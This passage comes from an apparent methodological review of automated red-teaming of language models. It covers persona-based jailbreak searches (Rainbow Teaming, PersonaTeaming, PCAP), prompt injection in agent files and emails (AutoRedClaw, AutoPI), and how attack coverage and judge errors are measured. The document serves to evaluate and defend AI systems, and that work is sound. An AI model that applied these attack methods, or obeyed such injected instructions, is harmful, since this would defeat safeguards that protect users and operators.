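where f(x) measures how well the attack works and d(x) gives its features.

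Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought this method to the red-teaming of language models. Their archive had ten risk categories and ten attack styles, so it held up to 100 attacks. Each round had five steps:

1. The software picks an attack from the archive at random. It also picks a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the attack to suit the new cell's risk category, then its attack style.
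3. The software discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target responds to the new attack.
5. A judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current attack produced. The attack with the more harmful response keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against two small Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures cover only attacks that survived the search, so they are a poor guide to how often a typical attempt succeeded.

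Different cells can still contain nearly the same attack. Samvelyan and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the texts in a set share more wording. When they removed the similarity check in step 3, the search reused a few effective attacks across the grid. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

The archive can also supply training data. After the researchers trained one of the Llama models to refuse attacks from 12 archives, the success rate on 300 attacks from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still reached a 39% success rate, so the training didn't block every attack the same method can find.

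RainbowPlus lets a cell hold many attacks. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, have the judge score each attack separately and keep every one that passes a threshold:

G[z] ← G[z] ∪ { x : f(x) > 0.6 }.

G[z] is the set of attacks in cell z, and f(x) is the judge's probability that the response is unsafe. Against one small model, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 attacks, while Rainbow Teaming could keep only 100. The two methods' attacks had similarly varied wording when the researchers compared one attack per cell.

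Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The average success rate across 12 target models was 81.1%, but a request counted as a success if any of its rewritten versions worked. The average also includes many older, weaker models. The rate was 29.0% for GPT-4o mini and 6.0% for GPT-4.1 nano.

Both methods require people to choose the risk categories and attack styles in advance. Samvelyan's and Dang's teams each name this as a limitation, and personas are one proposed way around it.

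### How PersonaTeaming works

PersonaTeaming adds personas to RainbowPlus. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on one target, GPT-4o. The 2026 version covers six targets and includes a study with practitioners. In both versions, the mutator rewrites a harmful request as the persona might put it, and the target responds once. The persona affects only one message, so it doesn't have to stay consistent over a long conversation.

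The researchers wrote four personas by hand. The two experts were a political strategist and a historical revisionist, whose descriptions emphasise skills and motives. The two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, have more demographic detail and everyday habits. PersonaTeaming can also generate personas of either type during the search:

1. A language model writes a new persona to suit the request.
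2. GPT-4o scores the new persona and the current one for fit, from 0 (not suitable) to 1 (perfectly suitable).
3. The new persona replaces the current one if fit(new, request) ≥ fit(current, request).

The fit score reflects the persona's background, behaviour and skills, and whether it offers a fresh angle, but not plausibility. Ties go to the new persona, and Deng and colleagues found that this stops the search from settling on one persona.

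GPT-4o assigns the fit score before the target responds, so the score is a prediction. The replacement rule doesn't use the results of earlier attacks. If the ex-partner scored 0.9 and the student 0.4, the search would keep the ex-partner even if every attack using that persona had failed. None of the experiments includes randomly chosen personas, so they can't show whether choosing personas by fit helps.

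### Nine ways of searching, six targets

The 2026 experiment compares RainbowPlus alone with eight ways of using personas. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged the responses. The success rate is the share of all attempts that worked, and the next column gives the share of search rounds with at least one success. Diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, so a higher score means more varied wording. All figures are averages over the six targets.

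| Search | Success rate | Rounds with a success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 58.2% | 0.592 |
| With the political strategist | 21.0% | 67.7% | 0.553 |
| With the historical revisionist | 25.7% | 78.0% | 0.580 |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 54.5% | 0.565 |
| With the yoga instructor | 13.3% | 55.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 62.2% | 0.632 |
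| With generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 60.8% | 0.670 |
| Generated experts, without RainbowPlus | 19.0% | 57.0% | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users, without RainbowPlus | 14.2% | 56.8% | 0.535 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, and generated personas combined with RainbowPlus raised diversity. The two handwritten ordinary users lowered the success rate, while generated ones raised it by only 0.7 percentage points, too small a gain to rely on. If each search made 2,000 independent attempts per target, as many as in the 2025 experiment, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because many attempts are rewrites of the same request.

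The 2025 paper reports gains of "up to 144.1%". That figure comes from one handwritten persona, the historical revisionist, used against one target, GPT-4o. The success rate there rose from 11% to 28%. Across six targets, the same persona's gain averages 68% and varies widely.

| Target | RainbowPlus alone | Historical revisionist | Generated experts | Generated ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
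| GPT-4o | 11% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 31% | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10% | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 22% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 21% | 25% | 15% |

The historical revisionist's success is also weak evidence that personas find attacks a list would miss. RainbowPlus already lists a historical attack style, and words associated with it dominate the successful attacks even when there is no persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that the revisionist may work well for the same reason as this style. The persona may therefore just apply an effective style from the list to every attack. Running RainbowPlus with only that style and no persona would test this.

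Generated experts are better evidence because the search can write a different one for each request. Their successful attacks used more varied language, while those of generated ordinary users relied more on storytelling and persuasion. But generated experts increased the success rate by 46% and the share of rounds with a success by only 7%, so most of their extra successes must have come in rounds that already had one or would have had one anyway. At the bank, this would be like finding five ways to get a balance out of the assistant where the testers had previously found three, which may help the engineers fix that problem but doesn't reveal a new one.

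Personas don't replace RainbowPlus's grid of categories and styles. On Qwen2.5 72B, removing the grid raised the success rate of attacks using generated ordinary-user personas from 11% to 21%, but cut their diversity from 0.65 to 0.10. With nothing to push the search elsewhere, the attacks became near-copies of one another.

Deng and colleagues tentatively conclude that motives and goals make attacks more successful, while demographic and everyday details make them more varied. The experiment can't separate these effects, since the experts also differed from the ordinary users in skills and profession. The bank could test this by giving its ex-partner and student personas the same motive, then removing it from both. Diversity scores may also count two attacks as different when they exploit the same weakness, just because the yoga instructor mentions her classes and the mother mentions her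 children.

### Practitioners writing their own personas

Deng and colleagues also built an interface in which people write a persona, have a model rewrite harmful requests to suit it, and edit the results. Eleven people who evaluate generative AI systems for a living tried it. They first spent about ten minutes writing attacks by hand and ten using categories and styles, then half an hour using personas.

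All but one participant wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including hobbies and personal background. When they wrote about someone else, they emphasised expertise and skills. They were more willing to write harmful content for an invented person, and one participant said writing as "I" felt too close. Personas may therefore make the work easier for testers, as well as changing what they test.

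The participants found some unrealistic attacks useful. One said the model had produced things they would not necessarily say themselves but that were still plausible and useful for getting past safeguards. Others used a suggestion as a starting point for their own attack. At the bank, a filter for realism would remove a generated message that no carer would write, but a tester might reject the same message and still notice that it refers to a joint account, which nobody had thought to test.

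One participant observed that most of the attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group, not like a member of it. This matters little if the bank wants to find any weakness, but much more if it wants to know how its assistant responds to members of the group.

Participants who edited more of the generated attacks had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining attacks is more productive than writing further personas. With 11 participants, this is only a hypothesis. Each edit is also another chance to succeed, and writing personas leaves less time for edits.

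The study can't show that personas worked better than the other two approaches. Every participant used personas last, after 20 minutes of practice, and for longer. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and they acknowledge that a proper comparison would need a larger sample and a varied order.

### PCAP: one search per persona

Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, report much larger gains. The team, from IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin, started with an existing method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). TAP takes one harmful goal and searches for a message that achieves it:

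1. An attacking model writes three variations of each message that survived the previous round.
2. A filter removes variations that have strayed from the goal.
3. The target responds to the rest, and a judge scores the responses up to 10.
4. The ten best messages go on to the next round.

The search stops when a response scores 10, or after ten rounds. PCAP runs six of these searches in parallel, one for each persona. A language model rewrites the goal to suit each persona, and the attacking model also receives descriptions of two attack strategies. If any search succeeds, all six stop in that round.

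The experiment used 50 harmful goals and targeted GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. The success rate here is the share of goals for which the search found at least one working attack. "Queries" are messages sent to the target, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Attacking model | Success rate, TAP | Success rate, PCAP | Successes per goal, TAP | Successes per goal, PCAP | Queries per goal, TAP | Queries per goal, PCAP |
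|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 97.3% | 0.72 | 2.98 | 56 | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 98.7% | 1.05 | 1.98 | 37 | 169 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 98.0% | 0.43 | 2.41 | 69 | 136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 100.0% | 1.24 | 4.18 | 30 | 88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 99.3% | 0.79 | 2.49 | 53 | 99 |

PCAP's 97.3% is not comparable with PersonaTeaming's 25.7% because PersonaTeaming's figure is a share of all attempts. When Llama wrote PCAP's attacks, only 437 of 6,740 messages (6.5%) worked against GPT-OSS 120B.

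#### Strategies or personas?

Morasso and colleagues tested the strategy descriptions and the personas separately. With Llama as the attacking model, strategy descriptions alone raised the success rate by 34.7 percentage points. The full method raised it by 37.0 points according to the paper's text, or 39.6 going by its results table. Either way, strategy descriptions alone account for about nine tenths of the gain. With Granite 3.3 8B, strategy descriptions alone raised the success rate by 7.3 points, and the full method raised it by 9.9.

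The division isn't exact, because strategies had already raised Llama's success rate to about 92%, leaving little room for personas to improve it. But this experiment gives no reason to credit personas with the headline result.

Personas had a clearer effect on the number of working attacks. On their own, they added 1.42 successes per goal with Llama and 0.42 with Granite 3.3 8B, whereas strategy descriptions alone barely changed the number. The successful attacks were also fairly different in meaning, and PCAP spread them more evenly across the strategies than TAP did.

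The number of searches may explain part of this effect. TAP runs one search, which stops in the first successful round. With six searches, six sets of messages could succeed in that round, even if all six personas were identical. A comparison with six TAP searches without personas is missing.

Repeating a search can also have a large effect on the success rate. If each TAP search with Llama had an independent 57.7% chance of success on every goal, two searches would reach

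1 − 0.423² ≈ 82%,

and six would reach more than 99%. The real figures would be lower, because some goals are harder than others and repeated searches may fail on the same ones. Even so, a bank that gives each of six personas its own search should also try six searches with no persona before deciding that the personas helped.

#### Counting the queries

PCAP sent between 1.6 and 4.5 times as many queries to the target as TAP, so successes per query are a fairer comparison. With Llama as the attacking model, personas raised the rate from 1.3 successes per 100 queries (TAP) to 3.3 (PCAP), but with Granite 3.3 8B they lowered it from 2.8 to 1.2.

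Morasso and colleagues also ran PCAP with a filter that removes messages too close in meaning to others in the same round. The filter cut the number of queries by about a third to a half.

| Attacking model | TAP: success rate | TAP: queries per goal | Filtered PCAP: success rate | Filtered PCAP: queries per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56 | 94.6% | 62 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37 | 87.3% | 96 |
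| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69 | 96.1% | 70 |

For Llama and Granite 4.0 H Tiny, the query budgets are now nearly equal and most of the gain remains, so extra queries can't explain the whole improvement. With Granite 3.3 8B, filtered PCAP does slightly worse than TAP and uses 2.6 times as many queries. The researchers describe the loss from filtering as slight, but for this model it removes PCAP's entire advantage in success rate.

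The comparison is still imperfect. The filter might have helped TAP too. The query counts are also for queries used, not queries allowed, and six searches can try many more messages on a difficult goal than one can. Because filtered PCAP also includes the strategy descriptions, the near-equal query counts don't establish that personas produced the gain.

PCAP's attacking model inherited instructions from TAP, including a stock phrase that some models copied into their attacks. The researchers removed the phrase and reran PCAP to get the main results. Before this change, PCAP's success rate was 96.6% with Llama but 81.2% with Granite 3.3 8B, below TAP's 88.7%. It isn't clear whether the TAP runs also used the revised instructions. If they didn't, part of PCAP's advantage comes from better instructions.

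The best number of personas also depends on the attacking model. Going from 3 personas to 15 raised the success rate from 87.3% to 100% with Granite 3.3 8B, and from 94.7% to 98.0% with Llama. With Granite 4.0 H Tiny, extra personas sharply increased the number of queries but soon produced few new successes. A bank with a limited budget could start with its four strategies and no personas, then add personas a few at a time while recording the cost of each new success.

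### Stereotypes in the search

Deng and colleagues warn that generated personas can be fairly stereotypical. The fit score may make this worse. If a model associates fraud with a particular nationality, it may give a fraudster of that nationality a high score, and the search will keep that persona. Some models in *The Personality Trap* showed this kind of association, making nearly all of their aggressive personas non-binary.

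PCAP's personas are closer to fictional villains. PCAP generates characters such as anti-heroes and antagonists, and its search uses only those with questionable morals. One example is a Peruvian transport manager and former antiquities smuggler who secretly funds rebel groups and keeps a parrot that imitates diplomatic speeches. This persona may help the attacking model think of unusual approaches, but the bank can't learn anything about Peruvian customers from it.

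A stereotyped persona can still expose a real weakness, because the target did produce the harmful response, but it is wrong to treat success rates as facts about groups of people. Deng and colleagues recommend reporting the personas that failed as well as those that succeeded, and describing differences in success rates between personas as defects in the target. They also advise building personas from people's circumstances instead of supposed group traits. In the bank scenario, the useful detail about the ex-partner is that he knows the security answer, not his ethnicity.

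### When the judge is wrong

Both methods rely on language models to judge whether an attack succeeded. In PersonaTeaming, GPT-4o writes the attacks, assigns the fit scores, judges the responses and is one of the targets. In PCAP, GPT-OSS 120B generates the personas, acts as the target and judges its own responses. The companion paper *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) uses the same model for all three roles and to filter out off-topic messages.

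Morasso and colleagues compared some of the judge's verdicts with one person's. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.65. This is reasonable agreement, but the judge could still make many errors. GPT-OSS 120B was also the weakest of the 11 judges in Anthropic's comparison for Bloom, though on a different task.

Judging errors favour the method that makes more attempts, because one false success is enough to count a goal as achieved. If the judge mistakes 1% of harmless responses for successes and every message fails, a search that sends 56 messages has a 43% chance of at least one false success, and a search that sends 90 has a 60% chance. If the bank's judge can check the transcript for an account balance, it will make fewer such errors than a judge that has to decide whether a long answer is harmful.

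In Rainbow Teaming, GPT-4's judgments of 100 responses to harmful requests agreed with people's 81% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (83%). Automated judging was less reliable in a separate test on cybersecurity, where the judge counted every attack as a success, while human experts counted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

### How old the targets are

The PersonaTeaming and PCAP experiments all targeted models from 2024 or 2025. Personas could be more useful against a model with stronger safeguards if plain requests no longer work on it, or less useful if it detects harmful requests regardless of who seems to be making them.

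A persona that doubles the attack success rate on older models may do much less against the assistant a bank uses today. Of the six models PersonaTeaming tested, the two Gemini models are the newest. The historical revisionist persona raised the average success rate from 18.5% to 21.5% on those two, and from about 14% to 28% on the other four. Generated expert personas made no difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash but raised the rate from 18% to 25% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The four older models come from different companies, so age may not be the reason for the gap.

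## Measuring which attack strategies have been covered

An attack success rate doesn't show how many different kinds of attack the testers tried. Coverage does, because it is the share of a defined set of possibilities that the tests have reached:

coverage = possibilities reached / possibilities defined.

The set can contain attack strategies, kinds of harm or combinations of several things. (The support coverage of a persona set concerns who appears in the tests, whereas coverage of strategies concerns how those people attack.)

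A coverage figure is hard to interpret without the list of strategies it was measured against. Suppose the bank's tests use direct requests, urgency and false authority but not gradual escalation, so they cover three of the four strategies, or 75%. The testers then replace false authority with separate entries for claiming to be a relative, a solicitor, a police officer or a member of the bank's staff, which brings the list to seven. If every caller in the tests claimed to be a relative, the same tests now cover three of the seven, or 43%.

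### Attempts, successes, balance and wording

Testers can count a strategy as covered once they have tried it, or only once it has succeeded. They can also measure how evenly the tests are spread across strategies and how much their wording varies. Suppose the bank tests the same assistant with two batches of 100 messages.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request: successes / attempts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 25 |
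| Urgency: successes / attempts | 0 / 0 | 3 / 25 |
| False authority: successes / attempts | 40 / 100 | 10 / 25 |
| Gradual escalation: successes / attempts | 0 / 0 | 5 / 25 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 18% |
| Strategies attempted | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Strategies that succeeded | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Wording | Varied | Repetitive |

Batch A has a higher success rate and more varied wording, but it contains a single strategy. Its personas include a solicitor who sends a formal letter, a nurse who types a hurried note, and a teenager who explains in slang that his mother said it was fine. Their messages share few words, so Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, would be low. But all three personas claim an authority they don't have, and one properly enforced identity check would stop them all. Conversely, adding "I'm her solicitor" to a direct request changes the strategy but hardly changes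 the wording.

In PCAP, Morasso and colleagues' search with several personas, messages with the same goal shared little wording (Self-BLEU of 0.02 to 0.08), but role-play still typically accounted for 30% to 50% of the successful messages.

Batch B also shows why testers should report attempts and successes separately. All 25 direct requests in batch B failed, which is useful evidence about the assistant. Batch A also has no successful direct requests, but only because nobody tried any.

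Counting successes by category doesn't show how many attack strategies a search tried. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the share of six threat categories in which at least one attack scores above a detection threshold. It sets a separate requirement for diversity, because a search could otherwise find many variants of one attack. The search found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B and covered all six categories, but six successful attacks, one in each category, would have achieved the same coverage. A lower threshold would also make full coverage easier to reach. The categories, which include data theft and misuse of tools, are kinds of failure, so a search could cover all six with few strategies.

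### Covering every pair of choices

The bank has 120 combinations of persona, scenario and strategy, and may not be able to afford a long conversation for each. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, uses a smaller set of tests that still includes every combination of any two values. For the bank, these two-way pairs are:

- 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of a persona and a scenario
- 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a persona and a strategy
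- 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a scenario and a strategy

That makes 74 pairs. Each test reaches three of them, one of each kind. The bank needs at least 30 tests, because no test can include two persona-scenario pairs, and 30 are enough if the testers choose the strategies carefully. They number the personas from 0 to 5, the scenarios from 0 to 4 and the strategies from 0 to 3. Persona i in scenario j then gets strategy

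(i + j) mod 4,

which is the remainder after dividing i + j by 4.

| | Locked out of app | Disputed charge | Change of address | Large transfer | Another person's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retiree | Direct | Urgency | Authority | Escalation | Direct |
| Student | Urgency | Authority | Escalation | Direct | Urgency |
| Business owner | Authority | Escalation | Direct | Urgency | Authority |
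| Carer | Escalation | Direct | Urgency | Authority | Escalation |
| Ex-partner | Direct | Urgency | Authority | Escalation | Direct |
| Scam victim | Urgency | Authority | Escalation | Direct | Urgency |

Every row and every column contains all four strategies, so the 30 tests cover all 74 two-way pairs. They cover only 30 of the 120 three-way combinations.

One of those 90 is the ex-partner using false authority to ask for another person's balance. In the plan, the ex-partner uses false authority only to try to change an address, and he asks for the balance openly. The caller who uses false authority to ask for the balance is the business owner, who can't answer the account holder's security question. If the assistant fails only when all three occur together, the bank could report 100% two-way coverage and miss the failure. Testers can add the three-way combinations that worry them most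 to the plan by hand.

Ruling out implausible persona-scenario pairs changes the denominator of the coverage figure. Suppose the testers have run 24 of the 30 pairs, a coverage of 80%. If they then rule out four of the six untested pairs as implausible, including the phone-only retiree who is locked out of the app, coverage rises to 24/26, or 92%, without any new tests. Readers therefore need a list of the excluded pairs and the reason for each exclusion. The other denominators also fall, to 70 two-way pairs and 104 three-way combinations.

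Deleting a test can also leave a gap elsewhere in the plan. Deleting the retiree's lockout test leaves no such gap, because he makes a direct request in another test and the ex-partner makes one in a lockout test. Deleting the scam victim's change-of-address test would leave her with no test that uses gradual escalation. The testers could fix this by switching her lockout test from urgency to gradual escalation, since she also uses urgency in another test and the student uses urgency in a lockout test.

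### Larger grids

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle et al., 2025) measures how well requests cover 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. The styles include slang, misspellings and role-play, and the techniques include citing an expert and presenting a false fact. GPT-3.5 wrote three requests for each of the 420 combinations, or 1,260 in total. The model had examples of requests that had already worked, and in one of ASTRAL's three versions it could also search recent news.

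The researchers compared these requests with 1,260 from the BeaverTails dataset, using seven models that are now old. On five models, at least two of the three versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many failures as BeaverTails. On the other two, the best version found 22% and 31% more. The result doesn't isolate the benefit of an even grid, because ASTRAL also learned from earlier successes. A fairer comparison would give the same generator the same examples and let it choose its own combinations.

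ASTRAL's coverage also counts the combinations that the researchers requested, although a generator may ignore part of a request, as Radharapu and colleagues found.

Ugarte and colleagues suggest combinatorial testing for larger grids, although they ran all 420 combinations in their experiment. The bank's rule would work here with 5 in place of 4. ASTRAL's feature values form 84 + 70 + 30 = 184 pairs, and 84 requests would cover them all.

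A generator can also use coverage to decide what to write next. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates attacks on personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which store instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them in later sessions. Its main grid pairs each of nine kinds of harm with each of 12 strategies, giving 108 combinations. Some attacks try to plant a malicious instruction in one of the assistant's files. Others start with the instruction already planted and test whether the assistant acts on it.

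AutoRedClaw keeps a coverage profile, a count of the attacks collected for each combination. It regularly directs the generator toward combinations with few attacks and away from stories and phrasings that have become common. Within the first 500 successful attacks, it covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations when the instructions were already planted and more than 65 when the attack had to plant them. These results come only from the guided search, so they don't show how much the profile helped.

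From the results, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 330 cases that covers 100 of the 108 combinations, or 93%. But the coverage profile also records whether the attack plants or triggers the instruction, and which of five kinds of file it uses. Including these details raises the number of combinations tenfold, to 1,080. Only 300 of the benchmark's cases involve these files, so it covers at most 28% of the 1,080. Both percentages are correct, but reporting only the first would give readers a much better impression of the benchmark.

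### Whether to use strategies equally

Coverage gives a strategy the same credit for one success as for a hundred. To measure balance, Morasso and colleagues had a language model label the strategy in each successful attack, then calculated how far the results were from equal use. For K strategies, where strategy k accounts for a share pₖ of the successes, the chi-square distance is

χ² = Σ (pₖ − 1/K)² / (1/K).

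The distance is 0 when every strategy has an equal share and K − 1 when one strategy has a 100% share, where K is the number of strategies. With the bank's four strategies, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a distance of 1.08. Because the maximum depends on K, distances from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

PCAP averaged 1.87, compared with 6.38 for TAP, the persona-free search method it is based on. TAP relied heavily on role-play, while PCAP used it less and had more attacks based on persuasion, historical settings and imaginary worlds. This is good evidence that PCAP's successes were more balanced, but not that they were closer to the right mix.

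Using each strategy equally often is a reasonable default when testers know nothing about which strategies matter, but the bank may know more. If 60% of the fraud attempts in its records involve false authority, a test set meant to estimate losses should give that strategy more weight. If gradual escalation is rare but leads to the largest thefts, the bank may want to test it more often than it would under an equal split or in proportion to its records.

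Measuring balance among successes creates another problem, because the result depends on the target as well as the search. Suppose each of the bank's four strategies succeeds ten times, giving a distance of 0. The engineers then fix the weakness to urgency, and the testers repeat the same tests. The successes are now 10, 0, 10 and 10, so the distance rises to 0.33. The assistant is safer and the tests are no narrower, but the search appears less balanced. Measuring balance among attempts avoids this problem.

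### Breaking a target often or in many ways

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows how far success and coverage can diverge. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. It uses an existing list of ways to write such instructions, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

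For each test scenario, AutoPI's full search writes an attack for each sub-technique in turn, then revises the failed attacks using a judge's explanation of why they failed, stopping at the first success. A second version does not use the sub-techniques and repeatedly rewrites one known attack. Damianakis and Psounis compared both with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

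| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| The known attack, unchanged | 10.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Climbing the Hill used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of that attacker's successes included a claim of authority. Measured coverage also depends on the denominator. AutoPI's full search covered 100% of classes, 91% of techniques and 59% of sub-techniques. Three of the attackers tie at the class level.

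The rates in the table are for attackers using the same amount of computation, except that the unchanged attack ran once per scenario. The coverage figures for the rival attackers come from longer runs, which if anything favours them. An attacker with more successes also has more chances to cover a technique. When Damianakis and Psounis compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's full search covered an average of 22.9 techniques, slightly more than PIMiner's 20.4, while Climbing the Hill covered 16.5.

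The coverage measurement is also somewhat circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to measure coverage. They checked this by comparing the attacks' meanings without using the list. AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in scenarios that the known attack couldn't break. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's by one measure and more varied by another.

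Low coverage can make a target look more robust than it is, since an attacker needs only one strategy that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. The model resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to insert fake turns into the conversation, so the general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

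Narrow coverage may also weaken later defences, because developers train models on the attacks that red-teamers find. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment by He and colleagues in which adding attacks built mostly on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite a study in which models trained on the same amount of data resisted unfamiliar attacks better when that data covered more attack skills. Anthropic found that training a model to spot malicious instructions in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user pasted.

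These results suggest that a bank may be taking a risk if it fixes its assistant by training it only on the ex-partner's false claims. They aren't evidence that AutoPI's attacks produce better defences, because Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a model on those attacks.

### Coverage inside the model

All the measures so far depend on a list that people or models wrote, but coverage can also be measured from the target's internal activity. Software testers have long measured which parts of a program their tests run. Researchers adapted this idea to neural networks with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a threshold. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied five measures of this kind to language models. The measures differed clearly between ordinary requests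 and jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards.

Neuron coverage has an obvious weakness in safety testing, because a recipe or a poem can activate new neurons too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to count only activity related to safety:

1. They give the model 100 harmful requests and record its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.
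2. They use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions in which these states vary most.
3. They measure how strongly each test request activates each direction.
4. They calculate coverage from the results.

RACC has six measures. The simplest is the share of the 64 directions that at least one request activates strongly. Another is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions that at least one request activates together, much like the bank's two-way pairs. The rest count dominant directions, levels of intensity, clusters of similar requests and requests that lie between clusters.

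Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three open models by adding different kinds of requests to a set of harmful ones. The table shows the average increase in the five neuron measures and RACC's six measures for two collections of harmful requests.

| Requests added | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.75% | 5.82% | 7.90% | 11.02% |
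| Paraphrases of existing requests | 7.77% | 1.74% | 21.65% | 6.74% |
| Harmless requests | 21.56% | 0.76% | 43.26% | 2.68% |
| Successful attacks | 9.60% | 7.67% | 12.89% | 17.89% |

Harmless requests raised the neuron measures more than anything else did, but barely affected RACC. In sets of 100 requests, going from two kinds of harm to ten raised RACC by 52% and the neuron measures by 1%. This is strong evidence that RACC improves on neuron coverage, at least in artificial test sets.

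It is weaker evidence that RACC measures coverage of attack strategies. Wei and colleagues examined some of the main directions and found that they corresponded to subjects such as deception, harassment, violence and self-harm. A direct request and a false claim of authority about the same account might therefore activate mostly the same directions.

RACC's denominator also depends on someone's choices, because the 100 initial requests determine the directions. In one experiment, the initial requests covered two kinds of harm. Test sets about two other kinds scored 25% lower on average than sets about the original two, although both had the same number of requests and harms. If testers explore a harm missing from the initial requests, their coverage could therefore look poor.

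A request can also score highly even if an honest answer to it would harm nobody. In one test, the request that added most to the measure of pairs asked how the model protects users' data from hackers. It activated 24 directions, which form 276 pairs.

RACC requires access to the model's hidden states, so a bank that rents its model through a hosted service probably can't use RACC. Wei and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and it isn't known whether the method works as well on much larger ones.

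### Comparing success rates from different tests

The mix of strategies affects the overall success rate just as the mix of personas does. If the bank had used batch A last year and batch B this year, the assistant would seem to have become more than twice as safe, even though false authority succeeded 40% of the time in both batches. Reporting the success rate for each strategy would prevent this mistake.

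Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons have similar faults. They say two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the tests measure it accurately. They liken some red-teaming studies to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but would not make them comparable.

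One of their examples is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for GCG, an established attack. For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, and another model picked the one most likely to be harmful. For GCG, they generated one response. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

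Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a very simple attack, repeating the request. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that makes responses more random. The attack was judged successful at least once for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had a success rate of 88% against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a sophisticated attack should at least do better than repetition.

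The requests themselves may be poor tests, in which case a high success rate on them isn't evidence of danger. Those 160 included questions about adult dating apps that a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Of ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable.

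Judging errors can also create a difference where none exists. If a is the true failure rate, t is the share of real failures that the judge detects and f is the share of safe responses that it wrongly calls failures, the expected success rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose two assistants each fail half the time. On the first, the judge detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe responses, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second, it detects 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both assistants, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors caused the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

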